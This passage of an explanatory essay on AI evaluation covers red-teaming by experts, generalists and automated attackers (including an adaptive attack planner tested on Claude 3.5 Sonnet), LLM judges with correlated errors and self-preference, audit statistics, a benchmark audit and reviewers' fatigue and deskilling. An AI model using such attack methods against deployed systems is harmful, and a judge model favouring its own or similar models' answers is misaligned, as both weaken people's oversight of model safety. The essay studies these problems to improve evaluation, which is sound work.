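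The study also combined the approaches by giving one group of experts successful attacks from the probe and the generalists as starting points for some of their tasks. This group succeeded more often than the other experts. Even on tasks without a starting point, it succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. With only 27 experts in total, that gap could easily be due to chance.

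Slack and colleagues found that showing people earlier attacks did not significantly reduce the variety of their ideas. The experts who saw examples covered the widest range of all, including areas that other people had rarely explored. The automated attacks clustered tightly together. A company could copy this arrangement cheaply by having its physicians spend some time on their own ideas, then showing them an agent's best attacks on the medical chatbot.

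At their workshop, Qian and colleagues aimed to identify other kinds of support for red-teamers, such as scenario libraries and suggested roles to play. A physician who has never attacked a chatbot might find it easier to begin by playing an anxious parent or an impatient nurse.

### Searching through variations

An attack that fails in one wording may work in another, and trying the alternatives is repetitive. Machines now do most of this search because they can make hundreds of attempts without fatigue. Srivastava and colleagues, summarizing Microsoft's lessons from red-teaming 100 AI products, write that automation increases coverage but people remain indispensable.

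Automated systems can also select which attacks to use. *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attacker built at NOVA University Lisbon for an Amazon contest in which automated systems attacked AI coding assistants. The researchers supplied seven attack strategies. A planner first tried all of them on a target and then favoured those that worked. In tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacks succeeded 29% of the time when the strategies were used equally often, and between 57% and 70.5% of the time with planners that learned from the results, although the team's own automated judges did the scoring.

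The planner has to balance using the best strategy against learning about the others. On another model, one planner used a single strategy for 147 of its 200 attacks and succeeded 85% of the time, while a second spread its attacks more evenly and succeeded 84% of the time. The team chose the second for its tournaments. A company that wants to find as many kinds of fault as possible should do the same, since the first planner's success rate is only one percentage point higher and its attacks reveal much less about the other six strategies.

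A search can also stop testing the harm it was meant to test. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, attacks on some goals never succeeded because prompt preparation had changed the goals' details too much. If the company's generator gradually shifts from overdoses in children to vitamins, its low success rate does not measure how the model handles questions about overdoses. A person should read a sample of the attacks, including the failures, to check that they still test the intended harm.

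### Judging whether an attack worked

Automated judges usually decide whether an attack has succeeded, because people can't read every reply, and reading harmful ones for hours can distress them. Amazon's contest used both. A static tool, which analyses code without running it, produced one score, and the final score combined that tool with human annotation. These are RedTWIZ's results in the three tournaments:

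| Tournament | Static tool alone | Final score with human annotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.8% | 27.83% |
| 2 | 28.7% | 34.93% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 12.29% |

Between the first two tournaments the tool's score nearly tripled, while the final score rose by only about a quarter. The tool's score alone would therefore have greatly overstated the attacker's improvement. Both scores fell in the third tournament, which Horal and colleagues attribute partly to stronger defences. The final score includes the tool's results, so the gap between the columns doesn't reliably measure how often people disagreed with the tool. The gap probably arose partly because the contest also counted harmful explanations in ordinary language, which a tool for analysing code can't assess.

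The team also needed its own judges to guide the planner. For malicious code, one candidate caught 98.8% of the real cases, but only 62.5% of its alarms were correct. The team chose a judge that caught 75% of the real cases and whose alarms were correct 88% of the time, since false alarms would send the planner after weaknesses that weren't there. A company deciding whether its medical chatbot is safe to release would have good reason to prefer the first judge and have people check the alarms, because a missed danger does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

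Such figures also depend on how common successful attacks are. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless explanations, about 85% of the chosen judge's alarms were correct. Only 11% of the explanations the team had collected were malicious. With the same error rates, only about 41% of the judge's alarms on that data would be correct.

Disagreement between judges can help a team decide which replies people should read. In Wan and colleagues' test, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies. Reading only the other 112, about a ninth of the total, would have covered 39 of the 48 attacks that the human annotator considered successful. This works less well for harms that all the judges overlook, which would still need a separate check.

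The judges disagreed partly because some assessed whether the model had complied with the request, while others assessed whether the reply could cause harm. A reply can comply without being dangerous, for example when a chatbot is asked for fake news and writes a story too absurd for anyone to believe. One judge wrongly flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The cutoff also affected the results. With the same verdicts on a five-point scale, the success rate was 4.6% when counting every score of 3 or more, and 1.3% when counting only the top score.

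The human labels came from one person. Wan and colleagues describe the limits of what an annotator can check. Someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept a false claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Judging replies well therefore takes local knowledge as well as professional training. A paediatrician from London can spot a dangerous dose in almost any country, but may not know that the brand name in the reply refers to a different drug in Lagos.

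### Rating how serious a fault is

Whether an attack worked and how much it matters are separate judgments. An attack that gets a model to recommend a slightly high dose of vitamin C and one that gets it to recommend salty broth for a newborn may both count as successes, but a company would want to fix the second first.

In Slack and colleagues' study, experts succeeded less often than generalists but rated their successful attacks as more severe on average, and their attacks often produced more sophisticated code. These were again the attackers' own ratings, and experts may use a severity scale differently. In Scale's process, generalists pass on attacks they can't assess, so that experts spend their time confirming the harm and determining its extent. This is a sensible use of scarce experts if generalists recognise what they don't understand, but a dangerous answer that sounds ordinary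 may never be passed on.

Severity scores look more objective than they are. Under the weights in the ARTEMIS study, one critical finding counts as much toward severity as four low ones. Lin and colleagues based the weights on the rewards companies pay for reported faults and consulted the university, but a hospital might reasonably decide that one critical fault outweighs 100 low ones. Once people have set the weights, a machine can apply them and sort thousands of findings. People should then check the top of the list, where a mistake could delay a release, and a sample from the bottom, in case a dangerous fault has been missed and would go unfixed.

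### Reporting what was found

A report has to convince the people who will fix the fault, so they need to be able to reproduce it. In the university network, the ten professionals made 71 submissions, of which two were invalid. The two versions of ARTEMIS made 22, of which seven were invalid, even though one of its modules had already checked them. The researchers and the university's IT staff sorted the valid findings from the rest. An automated system that sends hundreds of reports can easily take up more of the experts' time than it saves.

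A language model can draft much of a report, including the steps that led to each fault, and group reports that describe the same problem. If an agent triggers the same weakness with 300 different wordings, the developers need only one report, with a note on how easily the weakness recurs. Somebody with authority still has to decide which faults delay the release. They also have to decide who should learn about the faults, since a detailed report would help attackers too.

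To interpret a success rate, readers need to know how the team obtained it. Wan and colleagues recommend stating what counted as harm, the judge's instructions and version, the cutoff, and the expertise of anyone who checked the judge's verdicts. Chouldechova and colleagues add that teams should report a judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. It is just as important to report the number of attempts and the time or money spent.

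A red-teaming report that finds no serious faults needs even more detail. If it doesn't list the harms, languages and approaches the team tried, a hospital can't tell whether the chatbot responded safely to Hindi questions about children's doses or whether the team never asked any.

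## Shared errors and how a human sample exposes them

Evaluators often add a second automated judge to catch the first one's mistakes. This works only if the two judges make mistakes on different items. In the 1,000-answer example, the first judge missed 16 dangerous answers. An equally accurate second judge with unrelated errors would miss only about three of those, while a copy of the first would miss all 16.

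Most pairs of judges fall somewhere in between. An evaluator can find out where by marking each verdict 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then calculating the correlation between the two judges' marks. A correlation of 0 means one judge's mistakes give no information about the other's, and 1 means they always make mistakes together. With a correlation of 0.44 on the dangerous answers, both judges would miss about nine of the 16.

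### Nine judges worth two votes

Averaging n independent votes divides their variance, a measure of random scatter, by n. When the judges' errors are correlated, averaging divides it by a smaller number, the effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the average correlation between pairs of judges. For nine judges with r = 0.44, this gives 9 / 4.52, or about two votes. More judges would barely help, because at that correlation the number can never exceed 1/r, or 2.3. Three judges with a correlation of 0.1 would be worth 2.5 votes.

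*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations for nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four tests of 1,000 items each. In two of the tests, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. The right label in these three tests was the one most of 100 people had chosen. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two chatbot answers.

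| Test | r | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Explanations (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot answers (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

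The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates but made its mistakes independently of the others. In the simulation, all nine judges were wrong together on less than one in 1,000 MNLI items. The real judges were all wrong on 51 items. They gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts (about 9%) were wrong. A company that skips human review whenever its panel agrees would accept all 29 wrong verdicts.

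The panel still did better than its average member, which was right on about 67.5% of the MNLI items. Finding the best judge takes gold labels, so a team without any may reasonably use a panel to avoid relying on a bad judge. Panels sometimes beat even their best member. When Zhu and colleagues used labelled examples to combine five judges' verdicts on difficult maths, the panel was right on 93.1% of items and the best single judge on 91.7%.

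Choosing judges from different companies helped very little in Kohli's data. On the MNLI items, the correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and averaged 0.39 for models from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the instructions changed almost nothing, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the majority's score from 72.0% to 72.2%, while Dawid and Skene's method lowered it to 70.7%.

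Many of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but ambiguity explains only a small part of the result. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. If 45 people chose one label and 40 another, nine models that all chose the second label would count as making the same mistake. But even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

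Kohli also estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the first three tests. This comparison favours people because the label most of them chose counted as correct, even if it was a mistake. The ten people were also simulated by drawing labels at random from everyone who had rated each item. Ten physicians who trained at the same hospital might share more errors than a random draw would show.

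### Similar models approve each other's mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied what happens when a judge resembles the model it is judging. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so their measure removes the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

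If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full version of this measure also accounts for whether they choose the same wrong answer and how much probability each gives it.

Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to hard exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Some of that correlation is legitimate, since a good judge should resemble a model that gives right answers. After adjustment for the models' accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right, compared with 67% of those from Meta's Llama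 3.1 70B. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

Models that have learned the same false information could produce this pattern. If a judge model has wrongly learned that a child can take a certain dose, it will approve that dose in another model's answer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella avoided an obvious conflict of interest by having a Google model judge OpenAI's chatbot, but the two models could still make the same mistake about a drug.

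Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The researchers can't show what causes it, and their models date from 2024 or earlier. If the trend continues, each new judge will be more accurate on its own but add less to a panel.

### Judges that favour their own answers

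In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge favoured its own answers, including judges whose answers were among the weakest. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. A shift of that size can badly distort a ranking, since five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62. In a panel of all eight judges, though, one judge's bias moves its own average rank by only about 0.15. A panel can therefore dilute this bias even if it adds few independent votes.

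Comparing each judge with the others answers the objection that a strong model may be right to prefer its own work, but it doesn't show why the judge prefers that work. A model that gave a wrong dose because it had learned the wrong figure will probably approve that dose when judging, even if it has no preference for its own work.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested another explanation, that the judge can't tell which answer is better. It looked at questions the judge itself had answered wrongly or less well than a rival. An unsure judge might vote for another model's bad answer as often as its own, so a vote for its own bad answer isn't enough to show self-preference. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

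Other recent results are mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong sign that its judges were more lenient with their own model families. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that take images as well as text, and found some self-preference in all of them and some favouritism among related Qwen-based models. Self-preference is probably real in some settings and much smaller than early studies suggested in others. A team can check its judge by having people label a random sample of answers from several models, then seeing whether the judge is more lenient than the people were towards answers from the judge's own model.

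### Human labels that come from a machine

People are useful as a check partly because their mistakes differ from a model's. That advantage shrinks if a rater pastes the question into a chatbot and copies its answer. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model. Summarising is especially tempting to hand to a chatbot, so the figure is a poor guide to how often people do this when they only choose a label. Models have also improved a lot since then. The title of a 2026 survey, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, reflects researchers' concern about the practice.

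Evaluators can also cause shared errors by showing raters a model's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, annotators who saw suggestions anchored on them and became more confident but no faster. The model scored much higher against these annotators' labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. A company that tests its judge on labels made this way will overestimate the judge's accuracy.

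A team can check for secret copying by using gold items that popular models get wrong and looking more closely at raters who repeat the models' mistakes. A shared mistake doesn't prove copying, since people and models can make the same mistakes independently, as volunteers and the neural network often did in Gravity Spy.

### Paying people to find confident errors

Routing by confidence never sends people the mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* calls these mistakes "unknown unknowns", and they limited what routing could achieve in the study by Jain and colleagues.

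In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost proposed paying people to find a model's errors. Participants submit cases they expect the model to get wrong, and the payment rises with the size of the model's failure. A company could offer $10 multiplied by the judge's confidence in its wrong verdict. A dangerous answer that the judge called safe with 97% confidence would earn $9.70, and one called safe with 55% confidence would earn $5.50. People would then have a reason to search for the confident errors that routing overlooks.

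Someone has to confirm that each submission is dangerous, or the company will pay for false claims. For medical answers, that takes physicians' time. A confirmed case is worth following up because Attenberg and colleagues found that confident errors often cluster in a blind spot. If a judge approves the advice about salty broth, it may also approve other dangerous home remedies for babies.

The number of prizes doesn't show how common such errors are. Participants search where they expect to succeed, and once a trick has won a prize, they will try it again. Fifty prize-winning answers could represent most of the judge's mistakes or only one unusual kind. To estimate how often the judge is wrong, the company needs answers that nobody chose for being difficult.

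### Correcting the judge with a random audit

An audit sample is a random set of items, including ones the judge is sure of, that people label to check the judge. They should do so without seeing its verdicts. The company can then use their labels to correct the judge's overall rate:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all answers + average of (human label − judge's label) in the sample

where a label is 1 for "dangerous" and 0 for "safe". Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

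Suppose a judge flags 8% of 10,000 answers, and physicians label 400 chosen at random:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians flag | 28 | 16 | 44 |
| Physicians pass | 4 | 352 | 356 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

The physicians flagged 12 more answers than the judge, or 3% of the sample. Adding 3 points to the judge's 8% gives an estimate of 11%.

The physicians' labels alone also give 11% (44 of 400). Here the judge only makes the estimate more precise, by showing whether the sample was typical. If the judge had flagged 10% of the sample and 8% of all the answers, the sample would probably have contained too many dangerous answers by chance, and the formula would have lowered the estimate.

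The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. For the physicians' labels alone it is

√(0.11 × 0.89 / 400) = 1.6 percentage points

For the combined estimate, what matters is how much the differences between the physicians and the judge vary. The difference is +1 for 16 answers, −1 for four and 0 for the other 380, which gives a variance of about 0.049. The judge's rate on the 9,600 answers outside the sample adds a little more uncertainty:

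√(0.049 / 400 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 9,600) = 1.1 percentage points

The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of the standard error, so the 400 labels combined with the judge give about the same precision as 750 labels without it. If each label costs $5 of a physician's time, the judge saves about $1,750.

The sample also provides an estimate of how many dangerous answers the judge missed. Physicians flagged 16 of the 368 sampled answers that the judge had passed. At that rate, about 400 of the 9,200 answers it passed are dangerous, though the true number could plausibly be from 200 to 600. Checking only flagged answers would have found none of these. Even an equal split of the 400 audits between flagged and passed answers would raise the standard error to about 1.3 points, because most of the uncertainty is about the answers the judge passed.

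Human labels that were secretly made by a machine would be especially damaging here. If a quarter of them were copies of the judge's verdicts, the expected correction would shrink from 3 points to 2.25 and the estimate would fall to 10.25%. The calculated standard error would also shrink, making the less accurate estimate look more precise.

An audit can't reveal mistakes that people and the judge both make. If the physicians would also have approved the salty broth, the audit counts that answer as safe. A random sample will also usually miss very rare faults, so a bounty is better for finding them, while the audit is better for measuring the overall error rate.

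### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that with a random sample and yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number. Here ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's labels on the same answers. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half when

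50% ≤ judge's agreement with people ≤ score of the model under test

In a safety test, the model's score is the share of its answers that are safe. When the condition holds, using the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

In the medical example, the judge and the physicians agree on 380 of 400 answers, or 95%, while 89% of the chatbot's answers are safe. Since 95% is more than 89%, the condition fails and the limit of two doesn't apply. But ρ² is about 0.52, so this judge can make the human labels worth at most 2.1 times their number, and the estimate above achieved 1.9. Dorner and colleagues also describe an adjusted version of the estimate, from earlier work, which gives the judge's labels less weight when they match the human labels less closely. Here it would give them about 80% of their full weight and raise the 1.9 to 2.0.

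A better judge could save many more labels. If it had also flagged 44 answers in the sample, including 40 that the physicians flagged, agreement would be 98% and the maximum would rise to about 5. But high agreement alone isn't enough, because a judge that called every answer safe would agree with the physicians 89% of the time and save no labels.

The limit is harder to avoid when the chatbot is safer. If 99% of a chatbot's answers are safe, a judge that is wrong about 2% of them still meets the condition, despite 98% agreement. A company testing its best model should therefore expect to need at least half as many human labels as it would without a judge, unless it has shown that the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model.

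The proof treats the judge's agreement and the model's score as measures of similar abilities. This is reasonable for exam questions, where the judge has to work out the answer itself. In experiments with such questions, Dorner and colleagues found a maximum below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. On comparisons of chatbot answers, the maximum was always below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels helped somewhat.

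They point out that a judge can save more where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Checking a dose against a guideline may be such a case, but deciding whether a vague symptom needs urgent care probably isn't. The same limit applies if crowd workers replace the judge and physicians provide the gold labels.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro measures whether models can write code for real software projects, using automatic tests to grade each attempt. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro to replace a flawed older benchmark. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation, estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken too. Some tasks had tests that required details missing from the instructions,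 so working code failed. Others had tests that checked too little, so incomplete code passed.

OpenAI began with an automated filter that read each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews:

| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who examined the task | AI agents, in several independent passes | Five experienced software engineers |
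| How they worked | Agents ran tests and inspected the project's code | Engineers judged the task before seeing the automated analysis |
| Who decided | A researcher who read the agents' summaries | The engineers, with further review of disagreements |
| Tasks found broken | 200 (27.4% of 731) | 249 (34.1% of 731) |

This is a sensible way to use both. Agents can search a large project for a convention that clarifies an unclear instruction, which would take a person a long time. The engineers formed their own opinions first, which reduces anchoring. They found more tasks with tests that checked too little, 9.4% of the benchmark compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher. OpenAI calls the agent review conservative, but there was no third, better set of labels to show which review was right where they disagreed.

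The larger gap is that OpenAI reports no human review of the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, so the audit gives no information about how many broken tasks the filter missed. Tests that check too little may be especially easy to miss, because a model passes them and leaves no failure to investigate. If 10% of the unflagged tasks were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark.

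The earlier audit had a similar gap. OpenAI examined only the 27.6% of problems in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, but the audit doesn't show how many of the other problems had tests that accepted bad code.

A random sample of 100 unflagged tasks would have filled much of the gap in the newer audit. If ten were broken, the estimate for the whole benchmark would be 40%, with a sampling standard error of about two percentage points. At five engineers per task, the sample would have added 500 reviews to the 1,430 done for the flagged tasks. Mixing the 100 in with the flagged tasks would also have kept engineers from assuming that every task was suspect.

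## How the remaining work affects the people who do it

If the physicians auditing answers overlook some dangerous ones, even a very large random sample will understate the danger. Automation can make physicians more likely to overlook dangerous answers, because it changes what they read, how much practice they get and how much they care about the job.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out this problem for people who supervise automatic equipment in process plants and aircraft. Her argument runs roughly like this:

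1. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which mostly means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. Skills fade without use, so an expert who only watches may become a beginner again.
3. People have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than ordinary work.
4. People can't stay alert for long when almost nothing happens.

If all four are true, a person who supervises a more reliable machine is less prepared to take over when it fails. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training people.

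The first premise fits AI evaluation only loosely, because automated judging creates two different jobs. In the 1,000-answer example, a physician who checks the 110 flagged answers sees faults all day, which makes fatigue and distress more likely than in the second job, auditing the 890 answers that the judge passed. Only 16 of those are dangerous, fewer than two in every hundred, so the main risk for the auditor is boredom.

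The third premise is also weaker here. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while a physician usually has time to look up a dose before giving a verdict, at least until the queue builds up.

### Missing what is rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%. Experience doesn't prevent the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

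Part of the effect may be reasonable. If only one bag in 100 contains a weapon, an ambiguous shape is more likely to be an umbrella than if half the bags did. But a screener who adjusts for this will miss more weapons, and missing a weapon is much worse than opening a bag unnecessarily. Lapses of attention seem to matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials.

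Bainbridge concluded from older experiments that people can watch for rare events for only about half an hour. In those experiments the signals appeared briefly and vanished. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A chatbot's answer also stays until the rater moves on, so the half-hour limit may not apply to raters. The low-prevalence effect is more relevant, since it appears even when people control how long they look.

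Extending this effect from pictures to text is still an inference. Someone looking for dangerous advice has to understand what she reads, and a physician might recognise a lethal dose immediately even if she rarely sees one. If the effect did apply to text, it would distort the audits in the previous section. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are dangerous and physicians miss 30% of those. Ignoring false alarms, the audit's estimate would be 0.7%, and labelling more answers would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

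People may also choose to stop checking. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, users of AI agents said they saw less point in checking after the agent had repeatedly succeeded. Some chose to leave unimportant work unchecked, while others seem not to have noticed at the time that they were checking less. They were using agents for their own work, and paid raters have different incentives. But Bainbridge predicted the same of plant operators, and she doubted that paperwork would help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

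### Losing skill

The best-known evidence that people lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on. The researchers compared roughly three months before the change with three months after it, counting how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

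| | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point drop in unaided examinations was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The main objection is that this is a before-and-after comparison. Chance decided whether a given patient got AI, but all four centres adopted the software within a few weeks of one another, so there is no centre without it to compare against. During the study, Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The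 table's last row is consistent with this explanation, because even with the software on, doctors found adenomas less often than before it arrived, though this smaller drop could be chance.

The study is also a poor test of Bainbridge's second premise. The doctors did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, about four-fifths as many as in the first, so they had not stopped practising. If AI did cause the decline, a change in attention is a more likely reason than lost practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who were used to the software became less motivated and focused without it.

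A newer study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
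| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two after AI.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing measurable from the software, so they were less likely to come to depend on it. The inexperienced Norwegians were learning throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss.

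Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, found that study reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

This is weak evidence for a general loss of skill over a few months. Bainbridge worried more about the next generation. She thought the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never acquire the same skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a Polish study of six doctors, reports the opposite for colonoscopy, with better later performance after training with AI. Six doctors are too few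 to settle the question, but the result suggests that machines can teach people as well as replace them.

For AI evaluation, the risk of losing skill probably depends on where people get their practice. A physician who rates chatbot answers one day a week and treats patients on the others is unlikely to forget how to dose a child if an automated judge takes over the rating. A professional red-teamer who hands most attacks to an agent has no outside practice. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers became more accurate as they did more rating, but that doesn't show how quickly they would get worse if they did less.

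### When every item is hard

Routing easy answers to an automated judge takes away work that gave people a rest. It can also make old quotas unrealistic. If a physician averages two minutes per answer on a normal mixture but six on difficult ones, she can review 30 an hour before routing but only 10 when all the answers left are difficult. Keeping the quota at 30 would force her to rush or skim.

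Volunteers who can stop whenever they like may enjoy harder work. In *A new Workflow for Human-AI Collaboration in Citizen Science*, Gal, Segal and colleagues (2022) let new Galaxy Zoo users choose between the ordinary workflow and one that prioritized images that were difficult for a neural network to classify. The researchers randomly assigned those who chose the harder images to see either no message or one of four messages at the start of each session. One message said that computers were classifying the easy galaxies and added, "We need you to classify the hard ones!"

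| | Average classifications | Average sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary workflow | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| Harder images, no message | 36.0 | 3.1 |
| Harder images, "hard ones" message | 46.4 | 4.1 |

People given harder images spent longer on each one but labeled about as many per session, and their labels agreed with earlier volunteers' labels about as well. That is mildly encouraging about fatigue, at least for short voluntary sessions.

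It is much less clear that harder images made people stay, because those who chose them were probably keener to begin with. When the researchers matched volunteers who behaved similarly during a session, the group with harder images and no message no longer returned significantly more often than the ordinary group. The group with the "hard ones" message still did, but the matching used only session length, number of tasks and time per task, so it can't fully account for enthusiasm.

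The effect of the message is better supported, because it was assigned at random. It raised the average number of classifications by 29% compared with no message. That figure may be too high, since the researchers left out 456 users who had opted out of the messages. People who found the messages annoying were therefore removed from the groups that received them, while similar people stayed in the group that didn't. The paper's group sizes also add up to 5,529, although it gives a total of 4,971 participants.

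If the effect is real, people want to do something the machine can't. *Time-lapse imagery and volunteer classifications from the Zooniverse Penguin Watch project* describes a 2014 Zooniverse survey that fits this explanation. In the survey, 90.6% of volunteers said they liked contributing to scientific progress, and many hoped to discover something new. Work that is too simple offers little chance to do either. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching it to manual.

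Work that is too hard also drives people away. In Gravity Spy, newcomers who faced the full list of classes at once were more likely to leave without classifying anything. A project that automates the classification of all its easy images could lose its beginners as well as the images it needs to train them.

### Exposure to disturbing material

Red-teamers and the people who check their results may have to read detailed descriptions of abuse or violence. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) lists secondary trauma, distress and fatigue among the risks. It also lists the burden on marginalised workers whom companies expect to speak from their own experience of harm.

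A machine can read a graphic threat without suffering, so each one it handles is one that nobody has to see. But the people who review the replies it flags may see more disturbing material than before. Suppose 8% of the replies to a red team's attacks are disturbing, and a filter catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Someone who reads 110 unfiltered replies a day sees about nine disturbing ones, while someone who reads 110 flagged replies sees about 64. The filter reduces the total that people have to read, but if the company uses the saved time to test more, each reader's exposure rises about sevenfold.

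Zhang and colleagues accept that automation can protect people and save money, but they argue that it can also weaken red-teaming in three ways. People who only process a machine's output have less opportunity to develop expertise. They also lose agency, the ability to shape the work and make real decisions about it. Attacks designed to work everywhere can miss harms that depend on a community's norms or politics.

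They support this with the history of content moderation. When social media companies automated part of that work, they expected moderators to keep up with faster systems but gave them no extra support, which may have contributed to high turnover and lawsuits. Automated filters also sent moderators harmless posts, such as some about LGBTQ+ issues, which took time away from material that needed attention. Zhang and colleagues argue that portraying moderators mainly as victims encouraged companies to replace them, when companies could also have improved their conditions and made more use of their expertise.

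The essay argues by analogy and reports no new measurements of red-teamers' skill or distress. Moderators may learn to recognise violent extremism by seeing a lot of it, which is a reason to keep some experienced people on difficult cases but does not justify having them read thousands of obvious ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar split for moderation, in which machines flag clear violations and people judge the subtle ones. The analogy is most convincing as a warning that workers may not benefit from automation, since a company can automate in the name of their welfare and then raise their quotas.

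### What might help, and what it costs

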